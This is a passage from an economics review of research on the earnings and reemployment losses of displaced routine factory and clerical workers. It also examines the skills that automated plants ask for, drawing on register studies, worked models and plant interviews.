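These figures do not prove that moving was a mistake. The five-year average includes time without work, so someone who spends a year looking for a job and then earns their full former pay for four years averages 80 per cent of that pay. Operators who quickly found another operator's job had no reason to move, so those who became cleaners or care assistants may already have searched for a long time. Yakymovych acknowledges that skill, motivation and local conditions affect who moves.

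Lower pay within the new occupation contributed too. In Germany, the more routine a worker's old occupation was, the less they earned relative to others in their new one. In Sweden, routine workers' wages fell by about 7 percentage points relative to the average in their occupation in the first year after the closure, compared with about 2 points for nonroutine workers. This difference disappeared in the long run.

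American evidence is more encouraging. Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, used a survey that has followed the same Americans for decades and found that people who left routine jobs had faster wage growth in the long run than those who stayed. In an earlier version covering 1976 to 2007, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, Cortes (2012) found that routine workers who became professionals or managers had wage growth 6 to 12 per cent higher than stayers over two years and 14 to 16 per cent higher over ten. Those who moved to service jobs had wage growth about 14 per cent lower than stayers over two years but 5 to 12 per cent higher over ten. The more able routine workers tended to move into professional or managerial jobs, and the less able into service jobs.

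Part of the difference from the Swedish results may come from how jobs were categorized. Yakymovych grouped all nonroutine jobs together, so an operator who became a technician and one who became a cleaner both count as having moved to nonroutine work. If most displaced operators took manual jobs, early losses would be consistent with Cortes, who also found them. Cortes also measured wages, which only employed people have, while the Swedish earnings figures include earnings lost to unemployment.

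The most important difference between the studies is probably why the workers moved. For example, an operator might earn €2,600 a month and be able to become a technician for €2,900 or a cleaner for €2,200. While the plant is open, the operator will accept an offer of the technician's job and refuse the cleaner's. If the plant closes and nobody is hiring operators or technicians, the cleaner's job may be the only one available. A study of everyone who changes occupation will include many voluntary moves to better-paid jobs, while a study of displaced workers will include more forced moves to worse-paid ones. The first study could therefore find a gain and the second a loss even if each job paid the same in both.

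Yakymovych offers this explanation for the contrast with Cortes, and research on shrinking occupations supports it. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985. Some worked in occupations, such as typist or metal assembler, that later lost more than a quarter of their jobs in the United States. The researchers used American figures because these distinguish more occupations and because the career choices of the Swedes they studied might have partly caused the Swedish job losses. Occupations that shrank in the United States generally shrank in Sweden too.

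Edin and colleagues found that people whose occupations shrank lost only 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings between 1986 and 2013, compared with similar people in other occupations. This loss equalled 1 to 2.2 times a worker's initial yearly earnings, spread over 28 years, and was about the same when the decline could be linked to technology. By contrast, displaced routine workers in Sweden lost 2.2 years' pay in nine years.

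The estimate for shrinking occupations is lower because most people in them never go through a closure. Employers can reduce staff by not replacing retirees, and workers can look for another job while still employed. Edin and colleagues found that workers in declining occupations were much more likely to have left their original occupation by 2013, and that those who stayed did not do clearly worse than those who left.

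Losses were larger than average among the lowest-paid third of each occupation, who lost 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues explain this with a model in which changing jobs takes time, and people who would be good at the new job find it sooner. In this model, strong workers leave a declining occupation by choice because they can earn more elsewhere, while weaker workers leave only if they lose their jobs, and then search for longer. As the model predicts, the lowest- and highest-paid thirds in the Swedish data were more likely than the middle third to leave declining occupations, though the estimate for the highest-paid third is imprecise.

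### Where Finnish routine workers went

Maczulskij (2021), in *Occupational Mobility of Routine Workers*, used Finnish records to follow routine manual workers, such as machine operators, and routine cognitive workers, such as clerks and sales staff. The table shows what they were doing five years later, averaged over 1995 to 2015. It covers all routine workers, most of whom had not lost their jobs in a closure.

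| Situation five years later | Routine manual workers | Routine cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual job | 66% | 3% |
| Routine cognitive job | 3% | 59% |
| Abstract job | 6% | 15% |
| Nonroutine manual job | 3% | 4% |
| Unemployed or outside the labour force | 11% | 8% |
| Retired | 9% | 9% |
| Student | 2% | 2% |

Very few routine manual workers moved to nonroutine manual jobs such as cleaning and care. Finland gained these jobs mainly because new workers, many of them young, entered them. Twice as many routine manual workers moved up to abstract jobs, but they were less than half as likely as routine cognitive workers to do so.

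Maczulskij then looked at workers who had lost routine jobs in plant closures or for other financial or production-related reasons. After adjustment for schooling, age, industry and other characteristics, displaced routine manual workers were 5 percentage points less likely than displaced routine cognitive workers to be in an abstract job four years after the job loss, but they were also about 4 points less likely to be unemployed or outside the labour force.

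The manual workers' earnings nevertheless fell by about 15 per cent more. This fits the Swedish finding that operators had more trouble than clerks, but it is not a routine penalty, because both groups did routine work. Much of the 15 per cent could come from a small difference between the groups in the share of people with no earnings, because Maczulskij uses the logarithm of earnings plus one euro. On that scale, a fall from €30,000 to nothing is about 15 times as large as a fall from €30,000 to €15,000.

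### How much of the penalty is due to routine work?

People in routine jobs might have trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to their tasks. For example, managers might dismiss their weakest routine workers, but this is unlikely to have affected the German study's results much. German employers that keep part of their workforce must normally choose whom to dismiss largely by length of service, and the first-quarter penalty was almost as large at workplaces that lost more than 90 per cent of their staff, where managers had little choice.

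Less employable people may go into routine occupations in the first place, and this is harder to rule out. Comparing workers with their own past removes lasting differences in pay, but not differences in how quickly they find a job. An assembler who interviews badly may earn a steady wage for 15 years, then struggle to find work when the plant closes.

Schooling accounts for some of the German penalty. For each point of routine intensity, the first-quarter loss grew by 0.62 percentage points in the whole sample, but by 0.50 among workers with vocational training and 0.32 among those without. University graduates had no penalty. Weighting these figures by group size gives about 0.43, which suggests that differences in schooling explain roughly three tenths of the whole-sample estimate. Differences in ability that schooling doesn't capture could explain part of the rest.

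In Sweden, Yakymovych compared displaced workers with similar workers who were not displaced, but did not make the routine and nonroutine groups similar to each other. Among the displaced, 33 per cent of routine workers had no more than compulsory schooling, compared with 16 per cent of nonroutine workers. Routine workers were also more than twice as likely to be in rural municipalities, where there may be fewer employers. The extra loss for routine workers was about as large when Yakymovych looked only at manufacturing or only at workers with no more than a secondary education, so neither industry nor a lack of higher education explains most of it. Yakymovych did not do a similar check for rural areas.

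The Swedish study also left out 52 per cent of otherwise eligible displaced workers because their occupation was unknown. Large private firms were more likely to report occupations, so workers from small firms are under-represented. This would distort the estimated penalty for routine workers only if the gap between routine and nonroutine workers' losses varied with firm size.

The German study compares people in fairly similar occupations, but its main calculation has no stayers. The Swedish study includes stayers, but the groups it compares differ in many ways. Despite these different weaknesses, both found a large penalty that came mostly from time without work, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain the whole result. Automation may not be the only cause of the penalty, since Blien and colleagues point out that imports and offshoring also reduce demand for routine work.

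Neither study had data on workers' digital skills or how automated their next workplace was. The Genk survey covered digital skills, but only at one plant and for far fewer people. The German data also partly conflate digital skills with routine work. The task-based measure that Blien and colleagues used as a check treats setting up and programming machines as a single routine manual task in the 1985 survey, so a machine operator who had learned to program would be classed as doing routine work, like a colleague who only loaded parts.

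## Why is it hard for displaced routine workers to find new jobs?

In Germany and Sweden, displaced routine workers lost more earnings than other displaced workers, mainly because they spent longer without work. Registers of jobs and pay can't show why it took them longer, since they don't record which vacancies people applied for or why employers turned them down. There are four plausible reasons, and each has different implications for which workers we would expect to lose most and what would help them.

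| Possible reason | Who should lose most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The old occupation has changed | People whose occupation has changed most since they learned it | Learning the occupation's new skills |
| Similar jobs are disappearing too | People whose nearest alternatives are as easy to automate as their old job | Moving to a less similar kind of work |
| Local demand has shifted | People in regions that are losing routine jobs | Moving to another region |
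| Employers avoid older applicants | Older people, whatever work they did | Changes in how employers select applicants |

### When the old occupation has changed

A machinist who has run the same manual lathe since 1990 may be fully productive until the plant closes. Other workshops may still be hiring machinists, but for lathes that need programming. The machinist's skills are suited to older equipment, which becomes a problem only when the machinist needs another job.

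Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used nearly all online job vacancies in the United States to calculate how much the share asking for computer or software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. Among people who had lost jobs through no fault of their own, earnings fell more for those from occupations with larger increases. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

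They explain the result with a model that has two periods and two occupations, one low-tech and one high-tech.

1. Each worker has a skill level, and each occupation has a minimum requirement: L in the low-tech occupation and H in the high-tech one. Pay is proportional to the requirement, so high-tech jobs pay more.
2. In the first period, everyone applies for the best-paid job they qualify for. People with a skill level of at least H enter the high-tech occupation, and the rest enter the low-tech one.
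3. A new technology then raises the requirement for newly created high-tech jobs to H′, and pay in those jobs rises in proportion. Existing jobs continue with the old technology, so someone with a skill level between H and H′ can stay at the old pay.
4. Some high-tech workers lose their jobs. Those with a skill level of at least H′ find a better-paid job in their old occupation. Those between H and H′ no longer qualify and have to take a low-tech job.

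Suppose low-tech jobs pay €20 an hour, old high-tech jobs €30 and new ones €33. If 40 of every 100 displaced high-tech workers lack the new skill, average pay after displacement is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 33, or €27.80, which is 7 per cent less than before. The 40 who change occupation lose a third of their pay, while the other 60 gain. If only 20 lacked the skill, average pay would rise to €30.40. In general, average pay falls when

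share who no longer qualify > (H′ − H) / (H′ − L)

In the example, the threshold is 3/13, or 23 per cent. As the model predicts, the extra losses in the American data came from people who left the occupations that had changed most, according to Braxton and Taska's summary of the research, also titled *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*.

Everyone in this model finds a job immediately, so it can explain why displaced workers earn less but not why they search for months, which is the larger part of the routine penalty.

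The 45 per cent is also an average across all kinds of displaced workers, and the figure for factory workers is probably lower. Braxton and Taska (2022, *Online Appendix*) report that computer and software requirements rose most in cognitive occupations, both routine and nonroutine, and least in manual ones. Engineering occupations and business and finance occupations had some of the largest increases. The explanation therefore fits a payroll clerk or a design engineer better than an assembler. The occupations with rising software requirements were, on average, neither growing nor shrinking, so the rise in requirements is a different problem from the disappearance of routine jobs.

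Ivanov's research on Germany is closer to factory work, because it measures changes in tasks of every kind. Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, used a large official survey that asked people to choose their main task at work from a list. For 179 occupations between 1973 and 2011, the survey gives the share of workers who chose each of 11 tasks, such as setting up machines, repairing things or selling. Ivanov measured how far an occupation had moved between two dates with the formula

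distance = 1 − Σ(q × q′) / √(Σq² × Σq′²)

where q is a task's share at the first date, q′ is its share at the second, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of shares. The distance is 0 if the shares have not changed and 1 if the old and new tasks have nothing in common.

In an invented occupation, 60 per cent of workers mainly run machines, 30 per cent mainly repair them and 10 per cent mainly plan the work. The shares later change to 30, 50 and 20 per cent. Multiplying each old share by the matching new share and adding the results gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.35. The squares of the shares add up to 0.46 before the change and 0.38 after it, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 0.418. The distance between the old and new shares is 1 − 0.35/0.418, or about 0.16.

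Few real occupations changed this much. Among the quarter of displaced workers whose occupations had changed most since they entered them, the average distance was only 0.013. The invented occupation would change by about that much if its shares moved from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 50, 35 and 15. But the survey recorded only workers' main tasks and missed changes in their other tasks. For example, more than 90 per cent of educators and childcare workers chose teaching in every survey year, however much the rest of their work had changed. Ivanov therefore regards the estimated effects as a lower bound.

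Ivanov studied 14,527 people who lost their jobs in West German plant closures between 1979 and 2010, and compared the quarter whose occupations had changed most with the quarter whose had hardly changed. The high-change group was about four years older, had spent nearly twice as long in the occupation and was much more likely to do manufacturing work (65 per cent compared with 11 per cent). Its earnings would have grown more slowly even without a closure. Ivanov therefore calculated the earnings gap between high-change and low-change workers who had kept their jobs, and subtracted it from the gap between those who had lost them.

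Among displaced workers, annual earnings fell by about €6,900 more in the high-change group than in the no-change group. About €2,450 of this gap would have appeared without the closures, so the extra loss from displacement was about €4,450 a year in 1995 prices, averaged over the six years after the closure. This made losses in the high-change group about 90 per cent larger than in the no-change group. For the middle half of workers, whose occupations had changed a little, losses were 44 per cent larger.

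High-change workers were also 7 percentage points less likely to be in work and worked 27 fewer days a year. Those who found work were 9 points more likely to have changed occupation. When Ivanov compared only people who were back in work, the penalty fell to about €1,860 a year.

Ivanov reports in the introduction that people who returned to their old occupation faced no systematic penalty, but the detailed results are less clear. Those who returned to a high-change occupation still lost about €840 a year more than those who returned to an unchanged one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For people who moved to another occupation, the estimate was about twice as large, at €1,750, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Returning probably limits the loss, though perhaps only because the people who manage to return had kept their skills up to date.

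The effect of changed tasks on employment is much less certain than their effect on earnings. Someone who entered an occupation 25 years ago has seen its tasks change more than someone who entered five years ago, so workers in the high-change group also tend to have long careers in one line of work. When Ivanov measured change over the same ten years for everyone, the earnings penalty shrank but remained, while the employment gap almost disappeared. Changed tasks therefore seem to explain lower pay and changes of occupation better than they explain long unemployment.

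### Why similar jobs offer little escape

Displaced assemblers who can't find another assembly job may look for work that uses many of the same abilities, such as packing or running a machine. *Equalising the effects of automation?* (Dabed, Genz and Rademakers, 2025) studies how much these alternatives help unemployed people in Flanders. An earlier version, in *Worker resilience to technology shocks* (Rademakers, 2024), covers 33,352 people who became unemployed between March and September 2021. To measure how similar 1,435 jobs are, the researchers used a language model to convert each job's task descriptions into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by their cosine, as in Ivanov's formula. They also counted the vacancies and job seekers for each job and recorded how long people took to find work.

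People found work sooner when there were more vacancies in jobs they had done before. Vacancies in other jobs helped only if those jobs were in the top 5 per cent for similarity to the previous ones, and each helped only about 28 per cent as much as a vacancy in a previous job. An earlier study, *Markets for jobs and their task overlap*, also found that unemployed people do not compete for jobs if they have mastered only some of the tasks.

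Routine job seekers had slightly more jobs similar to their old ones than other job seekers did, but 49 per cent of those jobs were also routine, compared with 21 per cent for nonroutine job seekers. The similar jobs also had fewer vacancies per job seeker. People whose previous work was one standard deviation more routine could expect to be unemployed for about five days longer, or 5 per cent of the typical duration. Taking similar jobs into account did not narrow this gap.

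Easier access to similar jobs could even increase routine workers' disadvantage in finding work. In one simulation, Rademakers and co-authors assumed that a vacancy in a very similar job helped as much as one in the person's own occupation. Expected unemployment rose for the most routine job seekers, because their chances of finding work depended more on other markets with few vacancies. Job-search websites that recommend the vacancies closest to a person's last job could therefore do routine workers more harm than good.

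By contrast, when the researchers simulated a 20 per cent fall in vacancies for jobs with "production" or "industrial" in the title, the availability of similar jobs halved the disadvantage of the people affected. A production line manager, for instance, also coordinates staff, and could do so in a hospital or a warehouse. Workers can leave a declining industry more easily than a declining type of task, because the same task may be declining in every industry.

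These results may not apply fully to workers from a closed factory. The average person in the Flemish data was 30, and about three in ten had just entered the labour market. The five-day difference is also small compared with the months of extra unemployment that displaced routine workers had in Sweden.

The way employers choose between applicants may partly explain why only very similar jobs help. According to RFBerlin's *Why Firms Hesitate to Hire Occupation Switchers*, firms rely heavily on how close an applicant's previous occupation is to the vacancy. Applicants from closely related occupations face much smaller barriers, especially if they have relevant credentials or recent experience. An assembler who could learn a warehouse job in a week might still be passed over for someone who has already worked in a warehouse.

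Being too specialised is unlikely to be the reason displaced routine workers struggle to find new jobs. *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* (Bárány and Holzheu, 2025) found that displaced workers in the United States and France with unusual combinations of skills took longer to find work but earned more once they had it, because they were more productive in jobs that suited them. Routine workers in Germany and Sweden also took longer to find work, but they earned less.

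Outcomes for people who change occupation depend on the direction of the move. The cosine measure gives the same distance for a move from machine operator to technician as for the reverse, although the operator has much to learn and the technician has little. *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2023) replaces this single distance with two figures, both measured in years of education and training. Skill shortage is what a person still has to learn for the new occupation, and skill redundancy is what the person already knows but no longer uses. An operator who becomes a technician has a large shortage and little redundancy, and the opposite is true for a technician who becomes an operator.

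They applied these measures to more than 12,000 Germans who lost their jobs in closures. The table shows average annual earnings over the 15 years after the closure, compared with two years before it.

| Occupation after the closure | Loss of earnings |
|---|---|
| Same occupation | 8.7% |
| Any different occupation | 16.5% |
| More demanding occupation, few skills unused | 8.9% |
| Less demanding occupation, few new skills needed | 22.4% |

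People who moved to more demanding occupations caught up within seven years with what they would have earned without the closure, while those who moved to less demanding ones were still behind after 15. Most of this difference remained when Neffke and colleagues made the two groups similar in their characteristics before the closure, to account for the possibility that more able people might have found the better jobs anyway. The difference came mainly from rates of pay and much less from days worked, so it helps explain why routine workers earn less in their new jobs but does little to explain how long they search.

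The distinction may also explain why Swedish routine workers who moved to nonroutine jobs earned so little, if many of those jobs were less demanding than their old ones. Neffke and colleagues found that people tend to move to more demanding occupations when the economy is growing and to less demanding ones in recessions, so the kind of job an operator gets can depend on when the factory closes.

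Automation can hold down pay across a group of similar occupations. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, described 306 American occupations by how much each relies on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. An assembler could fairly easily become a welder or a construction worker, but automation affects those jobs too. Office management may be less exposed, but few assemblers have the skills for it.

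Fan's estimates imply that workers move less readily between occupations that use different skills, and that manual skills are the least transferable. A 1 per cent fall in an occupation's relative pay would reduce the number of people in it by 4.8 per cent when workers are choosing between cognitive occupations, 2.1 per cent when they are choosing between manual ones, and only 1.1 per cent when the occupations use different skills. If all occupations were equally easy to move between, the reduction would be about 3.1 per cent.

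When demand for an occupation falls, some of the adjustment happens through people leaving and the rest through lower pay. The share that falls on pay is

σ / (σ + θ)

where θ is the percentage of workers who leave when pay falls by 1 per cent, and σ is the percentage by which employers increase hiring in response to the same fall. Fan takes σ to be 1.34. With θ at 3.12, pay bears 30 per cent of the adjustment. For production workers, Fan found 40 to 45 per cent. Changing occupation recovered only about 20 per cent of the pay that automation had cost workers. In Fan's basic model, as in Braxton and Taska's, everyone has a job, so these results also concern pay and leave out unemployment.

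Fan expects artificial intelligence (AI) to trap office workers in a similar way. A data analyst could readily move into market research, but AI can do much of that work too. Fan separated each technology's effects into patterns, according to how easily workers could move from affected occupations to unaffected ones. The hardest pattern to escape accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in exposure to automation and 44 per cent for AI. Cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones, which partly offsets this disadvantage for office workers. Chinese import competition affected a wider mix of occupations, so workers could more easily move to growing ones, although its main pattern was only slightly easier to escape than automation's.

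The AI results are a projection, because Fan assumes that exposure to AI changes wages by as much as exposure to automation did. In Flanders, people whose previous jobs were more exposed to AI found work slightly faster than others. But they lost their jobs in 2021, before generative AI was in wide use, so the finding is a poor guide to the effects of current systems. The Flemish results for newer software are more informative about how technologies differ. The availability of jobs similar to those the workers had lost reduced the extra unemployment linked to software exposure from 2.9 to 1.8 days, because these similar jobs had more vacancies than jobs similar to routine work.

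### When the region is losing routine jobs

A displaced operator's chances of finding work also depend on which other employers are nearby. In *Regional Structural Change and the Effects of Job Loss*, Arntz, Ivanov and Pohlan (2022) compared 203 local labour markets in West Germany. Between 1990 and 2010, routine manual employment fell most in cities where large manufacturers had employed many people, and it grew in some other regions. The researchers matched displaced workers with similar people who had kept their jobs, then compared the displaced workers' losses across regions.

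One year after losing their jobs, routine manual workers in the regions where such jobs had declined most were 10 percentage points less likely to be in work than comparable workers in the regions where they had grown most. Their wage losses were also 14 points larger. A significant gap remained after six years. Displaced workers who had done other kinds of work generally lost less, and their losses did not depend systematically on the decline of routine manual jobs in their region.

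This is good evidence that demand matters in its own right, because it compares people who did the same type of work and had similar backgrounds. It also concerns reemployment, whereas much of the research on occupation changes and skill mismatch concerns pay. Mass layoffs and closures were not systematically more common in the declining regions, so the regions differed in what happened to people after they lost their jobs. Routine manual workers who kept their jobs were largely unaffected, even in the hardest-hit regions.

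Routine manual workers who moved to a different type of work initially lost almost 50 per cent more in wages than those who returned to routine manual jobs. Under Braxton and Taska's model, outdated skills would explain such a loss. Arntz, Ivanov and Pohlan attribute it mainly to employers' pay policies. Some firms pay more than others for the same kind of worker, a difference known as a firm wage premium. Suppose an operator earns €3,200 a month at a large car plant and would earn €2,700 for the same work at a small supplier. If the plant closes and the operator takes a warehouse job at €2,600, €500 of the €600 loss comes from leaving a high-paying firm and €100 from leaving the occupation.

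Up to 30 per cent of workers returned to a routine manual occupation by leaving a hard-hit region. Older and less skilled workers tended to stay, which left them more at risk of long-term unemployment. A 54-year-old whose house has lost value since the plant closed may reasonably decide that an operator's job 300 kilometres away isn't worth the move.

### Do employers avoid older applicants?

Reemployment fell sharply with age after the Swiss closures. Older workers have more outdated skills and fewer alternatives, and they are less willing to move, so they might do worse than younger workers even if no employer rejected people because of their age.

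In the Flemish data, vacancies in similar jobs shortened unemployment for people under 35 but had no measurable effect for those over 35. Employers may have been less willing to let older applicants change occupation, or older people may have applied for fewer jobs outside their own field. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In Ivanov's study, a large change in an occupation's tasks added about €4,900 a year to the losses of displaced workers aged 41 or over, compared with about €2,000 for younger ones. The older group also lost an additional 27 working days a year, and the younger group 11. A general reluctance to hire older applicants would not explain this difference, because it would also affect those whose occupations had not changed. Being older therefore seems to hurt displaced workers more when their work has changed. Kogan and colleagues similarly found that inventions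 that make an occupation more productive mainly hurt its older or highly paid workers.

Employment records don't show whether displaced workers struggle to find jobs because they lack skills or because employers assume they do. A 55-year-old machinist may be unable to program a new lathe, or may be able to but never get an interview because managers assume otherwise. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to compare how employers respond to applicants who differ only in age.

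A general reluctance to hire older people cannot explain most of the routine penalty in Germany. Blien and colleagues found a similar penalty among workers in their twenties, thirties and forties, and few employers would consider a 28-year-old assembler too old. Their study left out people over 50, so this reluctance could still add a good deal to the losses of workers near retirement.

### Which explanations compete and which combine?

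A displaced operator may be rejected for a new job either because the work has changed or because demand for operators has fallen. If the work has changed, local employers are hiring operators but want skills the applicant lacks, so a course in those skills could help. If demand has fallen, there are few operator jobs, and the same course would mostly change which applicants get them.

For displaced assemblers, falling demand looks more important than changed skill requirements. Software requirements rose least in manual occupations, and the link Ivanov finds between changed tasks and employment is fragile. The regional gap in reemployment is also large, especially for routine manual workers. Changed requirements probably matter more for clerks, engineers and skilled machinists, whose occupations still have vacancies but now involve more software. Lower pay could likewise be explained by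 outdated skills or by the loss of firm wage premiums. The West German evidence points more to the lost premiums, at least for routine manual workers.

A fall in local demand does more harm when displaced workers have few good alternatives. When operators' jobs disappear from a region, similar jobs often disappear too, so operators have to apply for less familiar work. Employers who are short of staff are more willing to consider such applicants. RFBerlin attributes one third of the increase in hiring across occupations in tight labour markets to looser selection criteria. In a town where a large plant has just closed, employers have plenty of applicants with direct experience and little reason to relax their criteria.

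Local decline and outdated skills can together delay reemployment by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an operator normally finds eight suitable vacancies a month and has a 5 per cent chance of getting each one. That gives an average of 0.4 offers a month, or one every two and a half months. If local decline halves the number of vacancies, the expected wait doubles to five months. The wait is also five months if outdated skills halve the chance of success instead. With both obstacles, it is ten months, so together they add seven and a half months, while each alone adds two and a half.

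Removing either obstacle would then save five of the seven and a half extra months, so one study could correctly attribute two thirds of the delay to local demand and another could correctly attribute two thirds to skills. For the same reason, other causes may account for more than the 55 per cent left over from Braxton and Taska's 45 per cent. A training course could also halve an operator's search and still leave it twice as long as it would have been with the same training in a region with more jobs.

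## Which skills do automated factories ask for, and whom do they hire?

A displaced operator who wants to return to factory work needs to know which skills automated plants hire for. Months of learning to program would be wasted if those plants need people who can follow prompts on a touchscreen, or if they are hiring few operators. Researchers have studied this through job advertisements, interviews at plants and surveys of workers.

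### What automating firms advertise for

Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, linked Danish firms' spending on machinery to their job advertisements between 2008 and 2021. They counted a firm as automating in the year of its largest machinery investment, if that investment exceeded both €15,000 and four times the firm's yearly average. About 31 per cent of firms (4,982) had such a year, and their stock of machinery roughly doubled around it. Import records suggest that they mostly bought equipment with autonomous functions, such as industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools. The firms include builders, shops and logistics companies as well as factories.

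The researchers used language models to find and sort the skills mentioned in 58,728 advertisements. They counted general abilities, such as working with other people, as soft skills. They divided hard skills into complex ones, which people usually learn in higher education, and simpler ones, which don't require a degree. Digital skills have no separate group, so specialised software, for example, counts as a complex hard skill alongside engineering and finance.

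Hellsten and colleagues compared firms that had automated with firms that would do so later. They did not use firms that never automated for comparison because those firms had lower revenue but more employees.

| Type of job | Skills in advertisements | Employment and hiring | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals and technicians | Soft skills' share up 8 points | Fewer hires, employment fairly stable | No clear change |
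| Clerical, sales and service workers | No clear change | Employment down, little change in hires or departures | No clear change |
| Production and elementary workers | No clear change | Employment and hires down, departures unchanged | 5 more courses per 100 workers |

Before automation, soft skills made up 43 per cent of the skills in advertisements for managers, professionals and technicians, so a rise of 8 percentage points is substantial. But the rise disappeared when Hellsten and colleagues used firms' imports of machines to identify automation, so the result is less certain than it looks.

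For production workers, the estimates for all three kinds of skill were close to zero. Advertisements for metal and machinery workers, who are among the most similar to the factory workers in displacement studies, also showed no clear change. Firms changed how many production workers they hired much more than the skills they asked for.

Across all occupations, employment at automating firms fell by about 8 per cent on average, mainly because they hired less. For example, if 15 workers left a plant of 100 production workers each year and it hired 13 replacements instead of 15, it would have 92 workers after four years without dismissing anyone. Outsiders would have 13 per cent fewer openings to apply for in each of those years.

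This fits the American and German evidence that routine employment shrinks mainly through reduced hiring, but contrasts with the Netherlands, where existing workers became more likely to leave when their firms automated. The contrast may come partly from how the researchers counted departures. The Danish total includes recent recruits, who tend to leave sooner than other workers, so with fewer recruits, the total could stay the same even if more longer-serving workers left.

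The skills in a firm's advertisements can change because it advertises different jobs or because it asks for different skills in the same jobs. To separate the two, Hellsten and colleagues used the formula

change in demand for a skill = Σ(Δw × S) + Σ(w × ΔS) + Σ(Δw × ΔS)

where w is an occupation's share of vacancies before automation, S is the skill's share of all skills mentioned for that occupation, Δ means a change and Σ means the sum over occupations. The first term is the effect of a different mix of jobs, the second is the effect of different requirements within jobs, and the third arises when both change together.

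In an invented example, 60 per cent of a firm's vacancies are for operators and 40 per cent are for technicians. Complex technical skills make up 10 per cent of the skills listed in operator advertisements and 40 per cent of those in technician advertisements, a weighted average of 22 per cent. After automation, 40 per cent of vacancies are for operators and 60 per cent are for technicians. The share of complex skills in technician advertisements also rises to 50 per cent, which brings the weighted average to 34 per cent. Of the 12-point increase, 6 points come from the new mix of vacancies, 4 points (a third of the increase) from higher requirements within the technician occupation, and 2 points from the two changes occurring together.

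In the Danish data, the within-occupation share ranged from 14 to 39 per cent, depending on the skill and the type of job, and the other two terms made up the rest. For production workers the share was 27 to 35 per cent, but the total was small. These percentages compare the sizes of the three terms, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. The calculation has no comparison group, so it includes changes that would have happened without automation.

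The lack of change in advertisements for production jobs is weaker evidence than the fall in hiring. Firms post about half as many online advertisements per production worker hired as they do per manager or professional. Hellsten and colleagues also adapted other researchers' list of skills, which was designed mainly for professional jobs, and they acknowledge that it may miss the skills needed to run and supervise machines. Employers may leave out skills they take for granted, such as using a tablet.

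Retraining records suggest that production work did change. After automation, production workers took five more publicly funded courses per hundred workers, an increase of roughly a tenth from almost 50 per hundred in the year before. Hellsten and colleagues think firms were preparing their workers for the new machinery. However, the records don't show whether employers or workers chose the courses, and the most common subjects after automation were transport, construction, metalwork and welding. Some of the metalwork courses may have covered computer-controlled machines, but none of the five most common courses was in computing.

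### What operators do after the machines arrive

Interviews at plants can reveal changes that job advertisements leave out. *Skills for Digitalization* (Davidsson and Steen, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 managers, specialists and union representatives at three Swedish manufacturers and one Norwegian manufacturer. The least digital plant assembled vehicles largely by hand and used digital tools mainly for instructions and quality checks. The most digital was a mechanical workshop that had automated much of its production and employed far fewer manual workers than before.

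At the three more digital companies, interviewees said operators had lost simple manual tasks, including standing beside a machine and watching it. Operators did more monitoring, repair and fault-finding, and moved between several machines. They were also expected to use data from the equipment to improve the process. Managers found this work harder to staff than data collection, and a group manager at the workshop admitted that the factory did not yet have the skills to make full use of the data.

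The work had become both easier and harder. The chief negotiator at the workshop compared it to using a photocopier, which anyone can do until it goes wrong. The new machines took less time to master than the old ones, which had taken many years, but the company now wanted operators who could also do repairs and optimise the process. An assembler might therefore quickly learn to run such a line under normal conditions but still lack the skills the company wants when it stops.

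Davidsson and Steen report that operators and technicians increasingly need to be familiar with programming languages. This is the strongest evidence from these plants that operators need more than basic digital skills. However, it comes from a handful of companies, most of them highly digital, and mostly from people who managed or represented operators. It also doesn't show how many operators write code rather than just recognise a line of it when a machine reports a fault.

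Lloyd and Payne (2022), in *Digital skills in context*, found much lower requirements. In 2018 and 2019, they carried out 74 interviews with workers as well as managers, engineers and union representatives at five food and drink plants and five hospitals in Norway and the United Kingdom. The table shows four of the factory jobs.

| Job | Digital part of the work | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Packing-robot operator, British food plant | Follows screen prompts to set up, start and stop the line | A few days |
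| Line operator, British drinks plant | Answers prompts, enters and reads quality data | Three to six months for the whole job, almost no time for the digital part |
| Robot-line operator, Norwegian confectionery plant | Adjusts settings by touchscreen | A week for an experienced operator, two years for a new recruit |
| Operator of automated picking system, Norwegian drinks plant | Monitors several linked programs and traces faults | At least three months for a former packer |

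None of these jobs involved programming. The confectionery plant is the best example of why knowledge of the process can matter more than digital skill. Ingredients vary, even with the weather, so operators touch, smell and taste the product and adjust the machine. A young recruit who finds the screen easy doesn't know what to change, but someone who has made sweets for ten years does, and needs only to learn which part of the screen to press.

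This gives displaced workers an advantage only if their knowledge is useful at the next plant. A confectionery worker who moves to another sweet factory may be able to use much of it, but a car assembler who moves there can use very little.

The automated picking system was the most demanding case. Its operators spent 80 per cent of their time on a computer, and the personnel manager said that some packers who retrained for the job never learned it. The union had insisted that the company give the job to operators rather than technicians. Norwegian and British hospitals used similar transport robots, but the Norwegian hospitals gave operators monitoring tasks that the British ones mostly left to supervisors. The skills an operator needs therefore depend partly on how managers and unions divide the work.

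*Digital technologies and the nature and routine intensity of work* (Szalavetz, 2021) draws on interviews at foreign-owned factories in Hungary, where new technology made work more varied only for relatively skilled employees. Other jobs stayed as routine as before, became more routine or exchanged one routine for another. Szalavetz argues that workers must already have enough skill for an employer to train them for more demanding tasks, and that managers have to redesign jobs deliberately. Otherwise, digital technology tends to make jobs less skilled or remove them.

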